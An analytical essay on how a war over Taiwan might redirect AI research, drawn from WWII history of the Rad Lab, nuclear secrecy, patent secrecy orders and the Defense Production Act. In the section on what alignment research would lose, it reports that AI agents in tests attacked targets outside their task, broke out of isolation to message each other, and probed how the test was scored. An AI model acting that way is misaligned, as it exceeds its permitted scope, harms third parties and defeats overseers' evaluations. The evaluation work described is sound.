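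The physicists also left with a large body of knowledge that had been secret. They wrote it up in 28 volumes, which McGraw-Hill published between 1947 and 1951 and electronics engineers used for years. Some physicists applied it to pure science. In December 1945, Edward Purcell and two colleagues from the laboratory used their wartime skills with radio equipment to detect nuclear magnetic resonance, the response of atomic nuclei in a magnetic field to radio waves. Purcell later shared a Nobel Prize for this work. Ten members of the laboratory won Nobel Prizes, so the war years did not end their careers in basic research.

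Others moved into influential positions. DuBridge became president of the California Institute of Technology and advised three US presidents on science. Louis Ridenour, an assistant director of the laboratory, became the first chief scientist of the US Air Force in 1950. Such ties kept the military in touch with physicists after their contracts ended.

Industry changed as well. *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (DuBridge, 1946) already described a new radar industry, which DuBridge credited to the joint work of British and American government laboratories and companies as well as his own staff. *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries* (Gross and Roche, 2024) studies how that industry grew out of the wartime programme. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) summarises an earlier version of that study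 and lists what the Rad Lab left behind: technical knowledge, people and organisations with experience in a new field, factories able to make the equipment, and the military as a large and reliable customer. Gross and Sampat call the customer crucial. Trained people made a lasting change possible, but companies would have had less reason to employ them if the services had stopped buying radar.

### Recruiting AI researchers

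AI research in 2026 is like physics in 1940 in that few people know how to do the most advanced work and they know each other, which makes them easier to recruit. They are also concentrated in a few companies, so a recruiter would need to make far fewer telephone calls than Lawrence did. Alignment research is especially exposed because the field is so small that if a few respected group leaders left, a noticeable part of it could follow, as Rabi's younger colleagues followed him.

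AI researchers would be harder to draw away from their jobs than physicists were. In 1940 a university kept a physicist's post open, and a government salary roughly matched his old one. The government also had the magnetron, the most exciting equipment in the field, and a physicist could work with it only by joining. In 2026 the frontier developers own the best models and the compute to study them, and they pay far more than the government does. Researchers who joined a government laboratory might have worse tools than they had before. The Department of War could offer classified data and real adversaries. This would interest some alignment researchers, because an enemy trying to deceive a military AI system is a severe test of whether the system still does what its operators intend.

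It is easier for the government to leave researchers where they are and ask their employers to reassign them. The researchers would then do military work, probably without making the personal decision that each physicist made in 1940. Those who objected could resign, as others have done before.

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They are Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. They serve part-time in a unit called Detachment 201 and advise the Army on adopting new technology. The unit resembles Loomis's committee much more than the Rad Lab. The committee included members from Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA and other manufacturers, and was useful partly because of the people they knew. Detachment 201 takes nobody out of a research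 laboratory, but in a war its members would know which researchers to ask for.

Nationality would be a larger obstacle to recruitment than it was for the Rad Lab. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, a large number of them Chinese, and the government gives security clearances only to Americans, with rare exceptions. In a war with China, even naturalised researchers of Chinese origin might wait a long time for approval. Excluding researchers from secret work can also redirect them. In Britain, security rules kept Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee at Birmingham, off the radar research that produced the magnetron. He worked on uranium with Rudolf Peierls instead, and in March 1940 they wrote the memorandum that first showed how a practical atomic bomb might work. If Americans with clearances moved to secret AI projects, researchers without clearances might make up a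 larger share of the people still doing open alignment work, although they could lose access to the strongest models.

The draft has no direct equivalent today. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and registers only men aged 18 to 25. Congress would have to pass a law to bring it back, and a draft limited to those ages would miss most people with a doctorate. But immigration status could have a similar effect. A foreign researcher who depends on an employer's sponsorship to remain in the country has much the same reason to stay on an approved project as a 25-year-old physicist had in 1943. A government could make this incentive explicit by offering faster residence permits for defence work.

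The loss of physics degrees has a closer parallel in AI research. American graduate programmes in computing rely heavily on students from abroad, and a war over Taiwan would probably stop most Chinese students from coming and discourage others. As in the 1940s, the effect on research would be small at first and grow over the following years. Alignment research would be affected sooner than most fields because it is young and much of its growth comes from newcomers.

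### How much people still matter

In 1940 the only way to get more physics done was to find more physicists, but AI developers now use their own models for part of their research. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it added to its systems in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

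If these figures are roughly right, compute has become a partial substitute for staff. A developer that lost fifty engineers to a military project could recover some of their output by running more copies of its model, if it had enough chips. Without chips, it would lose the models' work and much of its staff's work. A government that wanted to redirect AI research would therefore get more from controlling compute than from recruiting. It would also meet less resistance, because a manager can give AI agents a new task in minutes, whereas Lawrence had to persuade each physicist.

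But the developers produced these figures about themselves, and they benefit from appearing far ahead. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The share of code written by a model is a poor measure of research, since much of the difficulty is in deciding what to try and judging whether a result is real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI itself stresses that people still set its research priorities.

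An outside test suggests the same. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and newer models have appeared since, but they suggest that automation has advanced most in the work of junior engineers and least in that of experienced researchers.

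Recruitment would therefore still be an effective way to redirect the small group who choose the questions and can tell a good answer from a bad one, but control of compute would have more effect on nearly everyone else's work. Alignment research probably depends more on that small group than capabilities research does. A capabilities team can often check an idea by training a model and scoring it on a test, while an alignment team has to decide whether a model that passes its tests is safe or has merely learned to pass them. Extra AI agents help less with that decision, so a war that drew away twenty senior alignment researchers could do lasting damage to the field even if their organisations kept all their chips.

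## How secrecy changed publication and review

Many physicists who moved to war work stopped publishing because they had no time for research of their own. Earlier, in 1940, American physicists were already choosing to hold back papers on uranium fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, before any official required it. The government later imposed much stricter secrecy than they had agreed to.

### Voluntary censorship, 1939 to 1940

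The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In such a reaction, neutrons from one nucleus set off reactions in others. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found the idea alien to science.

After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again in New York to persuade physicists to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!", as Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. In March 1939 both men's experiments showed that fission releases neutrons, so a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard and Edward Teller then outvoted Fermi, who agreed to ask the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard's friends wrote to physicists abroad, proposing that authors submit papers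 as usual, to establish who was first, and that journals hold them back. Several leading British physicists promised support.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the plan to withhold fission results. They knew of it only as a private venture by two refugees. They expected others to publish first, which might cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report had also led them to think that Americans had already announced the main result. In April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments about uranium. Their refusal ended the plan, which had needed every capable laboratory to join.

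The next attempt covered only American journals. In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded editors to send him doubtful papers on fission. He circulated them by post among a few physicists and told the editors whether to print. Authors whose papers he stopped could expect to publish later, with the original date. Szilard had worried about young physicists without a reputation and suggested paying them extra for not publishing. Henry Smyth called the arrangement very successful and purely voluntary in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the government's official account of the bomb project.

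Some authors had already acted on their own. In February 1940 Szilard sent *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor, with a covering letter telling the editor that someone should consult Washington before it was published (Szilard 1940). He was also using the threat of publication to make a slow government act. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium.

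The journals probably shrank mainly because physicists submitted fewer papers, not because of censorship. TIME reported during the war that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Smyth noted that Breit's committee soon had almost nothing to review, because most physicists had taken war jobs.

The most valuable secret may have been a measurement that Fermi and Herbert Anderson made in 1940. They found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but George Pegram, Columbia's senior physicist, eventually insisted on it. German physicists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later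 historians give the German error less weight, because German scientists traced it to impurities in 1941 and the army still judged pure graphite too expensive. The secrecy also misled British researchers, who followed the French in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

### Compartmentalization and the Los Alamos exception

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, enforced compartmentalization, the rule that each worker learns only what their task requires. A spy or a careless talker could then give away only one piece of the project.

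The rule also kept mistakes from the people most likely to notice them. Someone who doesn't know where a number comes from or what it is for can check the arithmetic but not whether the number makes sense. Decades later, Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war, recalled a case from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. The staff handled enriched uranium in water without knowing that water slows neutrons and so reduces the amount of uranium needed to start a chain reaction. A visitor from Los Alamos saw the danger, which only someone who knew both the physics and the plant could have noticed. Feynman's superiors insisted that they could not answer for the plant's safety unless its staff knew the facts, and Feynman then went to explain the physics.

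Szilard told Congress in 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by about 18 months because it kept related findings apart. Nobody can check this figure, and Szilard was one of Groves's fiercest opponents.

Keeping groups apart can improve checking. The physicists who reviewed uranium research for the NDRC in 1941 did not see the British review of the same question. Smyth pointed out that the two reports were therefore independent, so their agreement that the work should expand meant more. The agreement was useful, though, only because Vannevar Bush and James Conant of OSRD saw both reports.

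Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Groves had planned to run it as a military laboratory. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, describes how Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi of the Rad Lab objected that a military setting was unsuited to research, and how Groves and Conant promised in writing to keep the laboratory civilian through 1943. Any cleared person there could get general access to secret documents on a division leader's written recommendation. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, also held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical work.

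According to a history of security at Los Alamos from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, Groves complained that people at the colloquium talked too much about the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade any discussion of engineering at the other sites or of production schedules, although the laboratory needed to know when it would receive its uranium and plutonium.

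Open discussion was most useful when plans changed. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium would detonate too early in the simplest bomb design, and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within weeks around a much harder one. Scientists who understood the whole weapon could probably change direction faster than those who knew only their own part. Having several critics also improved the calculations of whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

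The main argument against the exception is the risk of spying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but he worked on that design himself, so strict compartmentalization would have kept less from him than its defenders suppose. David Greenglass, another Soviet spy at Los Alamos, was a machinist whom Groves's compromise had shut out.

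### Secret by category

Wartime secrecy depended on contracts, clearances and patriotism. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it permanent and created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material to generate power. Anything in this category was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if a university scientist had worked it out without government money. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Information is usually open until an official classifies it.

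The act also barred the United States from sharing this information with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to let companies develop nuclear power, but added weapon design to the definition.

### What patent secrecy did to later invention

Before the Manhattan Project existed, the government had also begun to hide ordinary inventions. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the programme. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret. Patent examiners referred applications to reviewers from four agencies, including OSRD. Any one agency could trigger a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it. Inventors could offer their inventions to the government but could not appeal, and after 1941 they faced up to two years in prison for disclosing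 them.

The US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, covering about one in 25 patent applications filed during the Second World War. In the broad field that included radar, the share was between a quarter and a third from 1942 to 1944. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

That single date made the study possible. An application from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with open ones in the same field and filing year, and asked whether any later patent cited them. In simplified form:

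cited later = β(filing year) × secret + field-and-year effect + grant-year effect + error

If long secrecy reduced later invention, secret patents from 1945, which were secret for less time, should have been cited more often than those from 1940. Among firms without OSRD contracts, they were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited, after allowing for the difference between open patents of those years. Patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, so the subject matter alone does not explain it.

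The damage looks like a delay, because patents kept secret only briefly did better than those kept secret longer mainly in the third and fourth years after filing, and the gap then faded. Gross describes this as a lost generation of inventions. Secrecy had no measurable effect on OSRD's contractors, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with each other and with military suppliers.

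Firms also changed direction. When the office made a larger share of a firm's wartime applications in a field secret, the firm was less likely to patent in that field after the war, and this difference lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without OSRD contracts accounted for most of the difference. Products were also delayed. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, compared with about 10 percent of the terms from patents that reviewers had never examined. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant.

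Gross tested whether the secrecy orders worked by tracing new technical words from patent titles through other patents and a large collection of digitised books. Words from secret patents became noticeably more common only from 1945. The orders therefore seem to have kept inventions out of print, although this test cannot detect leaks to spies, which would not appear in published text.

The study has other limits. The Patent Office printed citations only from 1947, so the main test misses the earliest follow-up inventions, though a check based on new words gave similar results. Firms may also have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross doubts this, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

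In the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, Congress kept the government's power to impose secrecy orders on patent applications, but added yearly renewal and a right of appeal. The Patent Office now rarely issues these orders. It issued 1,171 on 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, about one in 5,000.

### The cryptography dispute and the 1985 directive

In the 1970s university researchers began to publish on cryptography, the science of codes, which until then had been studied largely within the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that presenting such papers at an international meeting might break arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers advised Martin Hellman to present his students' work himself, since the university could defend him more easily than it could defend them. The next year the government imposed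 a patent secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew it within months, after he protested publicly.

The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a committee of university representatives and NSA officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a committee member, dissented. Many authors submitted their papers, and the agency asked for few changes. The arrangement was the same as Breit's, except that government officials read the papers instead of fellow physicists.

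In 1982 the Defense Department had about a hundred papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego shortly before it opened. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that the Soviet Union gained little from open university research compared with its other sources. The panel thought the United States would be safer staying ahead than trying to hide its basic science.

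President Reagan adopted much of this view in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive keeps the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and requires an agency that needs to control them to classify them. This prevents officials from putting vague limits on unclassified work. The government has since reaffirmed the policy.

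The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and it excludes proprietary research. Most frontier developers' research is proprietary, so the directive would protect a university's paper on model oversight much better than the same work at OpenAI. The directive is also only a presidential policy, which a president could quickly replace during a war.

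### How the government could make AI research secret

Contracts are the easiest way for the government to restrict publication. Defence contracts commonly forbid a company to release even unclassified information about the work without approval, with an exception for fundamental research. The military's prototype agreements with AI companies leave such terms open to negotiation. A developer that agrees to a restriction will find it much harder to challenge on constitutional grounds. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ordered a former intelligence officer to give up the profits from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets.

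Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They cannot classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. Officials could therefore classify work done for the Department of War but not the research of an independent alignment group.

To go further, the government would need something like the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass it, because no agency now has the authority to classify private AI research and courts require clear authorisation for decisions of great economic importance. They think the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first, is a poor substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to restrict publication.

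Under U.S. export rules, explaining a technology on the government's control list to a Chinese citizen on a work visa in California counts as exporting it to China, unless the information is published or comes from fundamental research. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended the rules to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, but it dropped the measure in May before it took effect. A wartime administration could restore it quickly. Patent secrecy orders would matter less than in 1942, because they don't apply to developers that never file for a patent.

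The First Amendment is the main limit on the government's power to stop publication. An order that blocks publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. In 1971 the government lost its case to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test that emerged from the case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published much of the information, so no higher court ruled on born secrecy.

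Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative danger from AI would pass this test, noting that the government had hard evidence of what a nuclear bomb could do. A war would help the government's case. The Supreme Court said in 1931 that nobody would object if the government stopped a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. That example is fairly close to a paper on guiding drones against ships near Taiwan, but not to one on detecting deception in language models.

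Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect algorithms, which people write and discuss, more than weights, which are instructions to a machine. If courts do so, outside alignment researchers would keep the right to publish their methods but could lose access to the models they need to test them on.

### What alignment research would lose

Frontier developers already withhold much of their work, but some outsiders have partial access, which a war would threaten. In 2026 UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, before its release, with the company's anti-hacking filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that the model, without being asked, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs by tampering with software that others rely on. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6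 Sol, was 6.3 percent. Testers who had only the public version, which refuses advanced hacking requests, could not have measured this.

In a worse incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Alignment researchers anywhere can now use that finding to design better tests.

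This access depends on the companies' consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Neither promise gives evaluators a legal right to access. If a company moved its strongest model to a classified military network, it could let in only evaluators with clearances and a need to know. Some METR staff might qualify, but few foreign evaluators would, and the 1946 act shows how quickly Washington can shut out even a close ally. UK AISI would probably keep some access through intelligence ties, but it might no longer be able to publish.

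The developer's own alignment team would keep its access, but outside critics could no longer check its work. A company that says its model follows orders has an interest in believing so, and officers would have little basis for disagreeing. Outside groups would lose the results they build on. Gross's patent data suggest the same division between insiders and outsiders, since contractors who could share secrets suffered no measurable loss while others did. Patents are a poor stand-in for research papers, though, and three or four lost years are a much longer time in AI than in 1940s chemistry.

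A classified programme could copy Los Alamos and let cleared alignment researchers from rival companies discuss failures with each other. In some respects they might learn more than they do now, when commercial secrecy keeps the companies apart. But an official would have to allow these discussions, as Groves reluctantly did, and the programme would leave out the academics and foreign researchers who do much of the published work.

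### The case for secrecy

Open research also helps people who want to misuse AI. A paper on how a model's safeguards fail is useful to anyone who wants to break them, and a training method that makes a model obey its operators will work for a hostile army too. Alignment tests need some secrecy because a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to pass them. The carbon measurement shows that withholding a result can help keep a rival on the wrong path for years.

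Researchers have drawn different lessons for AI from nuclear secrecy. Hatz's review reports Katja Grace's finding that Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success but probably prepared the way for later censorship. Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies and concludes that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would let key ideas out and leave rivals close behind. He warns against postponing safety work until powerful AI is almost ready, because a secret lead would leave too little time to do it. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy worsens decisions within governments and reduces trust between them.

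Secrecy works best when the secret is narrow and only a few people could rediscover it. The absorption of neutrons in carbon was such a secret, as are a model's weights or the details of an attack that defeats its safeguards. General methods are harder to hide, because many groups are working on the same problems and Chinese laboratories are among the strongest. Restricting weights and specific attacks while leaving methods open would keep much of the security benefit and lose less of the research. Officials in a war over Taiwan may restrict more than this. In the Second World War, patent reviewers could lift a secrecy order as soon as an invention stopped being sensitive, but they risked nothing by leaving a harmless order in place and mostly waited until the fighting was nearly over.

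## How scarce materials were assigned to military projects

Wartime laboratories competed with shipyards and aircraft factories for copper wire, steel, vacuum tubes and machine tools. By 1942 the armed services had ordered more than American industry could make, so the government ranked the orders to decide who got materials, rather than leaving it to buyers' ability to pay.

### How a priority rating worked

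President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to run the war economy, with Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, as chairman. "Claimant agencies", such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, requested the goods they needed for the war. The Board, or for most military orders a joint Army and Navy body, then gave each order a priority rating, which obliged suppliers to fill it before lower-rated ones. The contractor copied the rating onto its own orders, and its suppliers did the same, so a rating on a radar set reached the mill that drew the copper for its wiring.

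Suppose a mill could produce 50 tons of copper in a month and had orders for 90. It would fill the highest-rated orders first, then the next grade, and so on until the copper ran out. Buyers without a rating had to wait, for some metals until late in the war.

Ratings put orders in sequence but did not limit how much each agency could ask for. Every officer wanted a high rating, and top-rated orders soon exceeded the supply of some materials. In mid-1942 officials added new grades above the old top one, but orders in those grades soon outgrew supply too. The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced that November and fully implemented by mid-1943, worked better. Each quarter the claimant agencies stated how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed tonnage to divide among its contractors. The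 Navy could still put destroyers ahead of landing craft, but it could no longer get more steel by calling both urgent. One claimant was an office for civilian needs, which argued for ordinary industry, though often without much success.

### The Manhattan Project's rating and the Treasury's silver

In the summer of 1942, the highest priority ratings for materials ran from AA-1 down to AA-4, with AAA for emergencies. The Army gave the atomic bomb project AA-3. It kept AA-1 and AA-2 for weapons that the forces needed at once, and nobody could promise that the bomb would work.

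General Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Within days he asked Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, to sign a letter letting the project use AAA, the highest priority rating. By Groves's later account, Nelson refused until Groves said he would have to advise the president to abandon the project because the Board would not cooperate. Nelson then signed. The project was no nearer to a bomb than it had been in July, and it got the better rating because Groves was willing to take the dispute to the White House. He kept the lower AA-3 rating for routine orders and used AAA only when an order got stuck, since each AAA order delayed someone else's. The project's general rating did not rise to AA-1 until 1944.

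A priority rating could not increase the supply of copper, however. One of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge used huge electromagnets, whose windings would have taken thousands of tons of copper that the services wanted for ammunition. Silver conducts electricity slightly better, and the Treasury had a great deal of it. In August 1942 Colonel Kenneth Nichols, an engineer on the project, asked Daniel Bell, the under secretary of the Treasury, for several thousand tons.

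The Treasury lent about 14,700 tons of silver. Contractors cast the bars into billets, rolled them into strip and wound the strip into coils, while guards watched and workers saved the filings. The Army returned nearly all the silver, the last of it in 1970.

The loan took little away from the rest of the war effort because the silver had been sitting unused. AI has no obvious equivalent to that idle silver, since owners of AI chips generally use them as soon as they have the electricity to run them. A military project that takes chips therefore usually takes them from another user.

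### How OSRD ranked its projects

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) did not control how copper was allocated. Its contractors needed priority ratings like everyone else, but they bought in small quantities. A few hundred pounds of wire for a laboratory hardly delayed a shipyard, so officials could give research high ratings with little effect on production. Skilled people and factory capacity were harder to allocate.

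OSRD's budget shows how it applied Bush's test of whether research would be useful in the current war. Gross and Sampat report that the NDRC branch reorganised in December 1942 into 18 divisions, plus some smaller panels and sections. The radar and rocket divisions were the largest. The medical branch had a budget one-tenth the size of the NDRC's, although disease had killed more American servicemen than battle in nearly every earlier war. The divisions worked fairly independently, so specialists made most of the choices between radar projects. The closest equivalent to a priority rating for people was a draft deferment.

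A frontier AI developer buys much more than those laboratories did. It trains and tests its models on large numbers of the chips that the military would want, so giving it a high priority rating would make other buyers wait.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Levin (2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst, told a House committee that many of its provisions followed the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. In 1953 Congress let four of the law's seven original titles lapse. These covered the requisition of property, wages and prices, labour disputes, and consumer and property credit. Under this law, the government can therefore no longer requisition a data centre, but it can claim first use of one.

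Three titles of the Defense Production Act (DPA) remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president put defence contracts first and allocate materials. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and some separate powers, including one to make voluntary agreements with companies.

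The Commerce Department runs the modern rating system. A government agency puts a rating and a delivery date on its contract. A "DO" order comes before unrated orders, and a "DX" order, which the Pentagon reserves for a short list of programmes, comes before both. The company must accept the order, delay other customers' orders if necessary and pass the rating on to its suppliers.

The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. It may also refuse if it makes the product only for its own use and has sold none for two years. A developer that used its strongest model only internally might rely on this last exception, but a cloud provider that rents out computing could not.

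Allocation is a stronger power that lets officials make a company reserve part of its capacity for rated orders, tell it to start or stop an activity, or limit how much of a material one user may have. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The law firm Jones Walker says the power has been "largely untested since the Korean War", and courts have therefore given little guidance on how far it extends.

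To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president must also find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". In 2026 a president might struggle to show this for AI chips, since the Pentagon can buy them like any other customer, but it would be easy after the loss of Taiwan's factories.

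The government has used the Defense Production Act for technology before. The Pentagon regularly puts ratings on software and IT services, according to the national security law publication Lawfare. In the 1990s the government used Title III of the Act to help American firms make wafers of gallium arsenide, a semiconductor useful in radar. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A government that wanted to allocate compute would first need to know where it was, much as the National Defense Research Committee had to survey university laboratories in 1940.

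### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has recently done so for months at a time. A law of December 2025 moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Trump signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes it extended. The committee draft sets the new expiry date at 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

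The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and restrict the priority powers in Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Senate had no matching bill in mid-August. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) treats another short extension, into early 2027, as one of the likelier outcomes for the many laws and programmes that expire together in December.

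A lapse in the Act would do less damage than one might expect. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The earlier lapse covered the entire 1991 Gulf War, when the government relied on priority powers in other laws, including the one that governs the draft. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new rated contracts, but the law firm Haynes Boone notes that they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. Congress would also probably renew the Act within days of the start of a war over Taiwan.

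### Chips, data centres and models

Under the wording of the Act, the president can allocate chips as materials, data centres as facilities, and time on a cloud company's computers as a service, so the legal case for claiming compute is fairly strong. The case is weaker for AI models, and how much weaker depends on what the government orders.

An order for an AI model on the terms the company already offers would resemble other software orders. Disputes arise when the government wants the same model without the company's limits on its use. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon threatened early in 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic for this purpose, then apparently dropped the idea. The argument for the government is that the software is the same and only the contract changes, and that the law exists to keep a supplier's preferences from delaying defence work. The argument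 against is that a model without those limits may be a product the company has never sold, and the Act does not clearly let officials demand one.

Retraining a model to remove refusals that its developer trained into it looks much more like making a new product. The government could still argue that the Act applies, because the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. The Act also lets the president require anyone he finds capable of performing a contract to accept it, which could include a company that has never sold the item. But the courts' demand for clear authorisation would weaken that argument, because Congress wrote these words with factories in mind.

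The disagreement is over whether the Act lets the government decide only who gets a company's output first, or also what the company must make. No court has settled this for AI. A government that wanted to change what AI researchers work on could largely avoid the question by claiming their chips, because that would not require a ruling about models.

The US government could also use the Defense Production Act to influence who gets compute through the electricity supply. Trump has given the energy and interior secretaries their own authority to use certain of the Act's powers over energy, according to Mondaq's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under The Defense Production Act (Trump EO Tracker)*. If electricity ran short in a war, an official choosing which data centres received it would also affect which organisations could run their AI models.

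### Why the same claim costs more when supply stops

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on new chips. Suppose American companies own 100 units of compute, the total grows 2.5-fold a year, and the Department of War takes 20 units and keeps them. Civilian users drop to 80 at once. After *t* years they have:

civilian compute = 100 × 2.5^t − 20

They return to 100 when 2.5^t = 1.2, which gives *t* = ln 1.2 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 0.2 years. New chips therefore offset the military claim in about ten weeks. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's AI compute, this would take about eight weeks.

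Now suppose that imports have stopped and nothing replaces them. The total stays at 100, and civilians keep 80 until someone builds new supply.

| Time after the claim | Total, growing supply | Left for civilians | Total, frozen supply | Left for civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| About 10 weeks | 120 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 1 year | 250 | 230 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 years | 625 | 605 | 100 | 80 |

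The military holds 20 units in both cases. After a year, those units are 8 percent of a growing supply but still 20 percent of a frozen one. If supply is growing, a company can postpone some training runs until the next chips arrive, but if it is frozen, the company has to cancel some runs or take chips from paying customers.

The freeze reduces civilian supply much more than the claim does. Without a war, civilians would have had 250 units after a year. They have 80, and missing imports account for 150 of the 170 lost units. But a freeze also makes a claim more likely, because the Pentagon could no longer get what it needed by placing an ordinary order.

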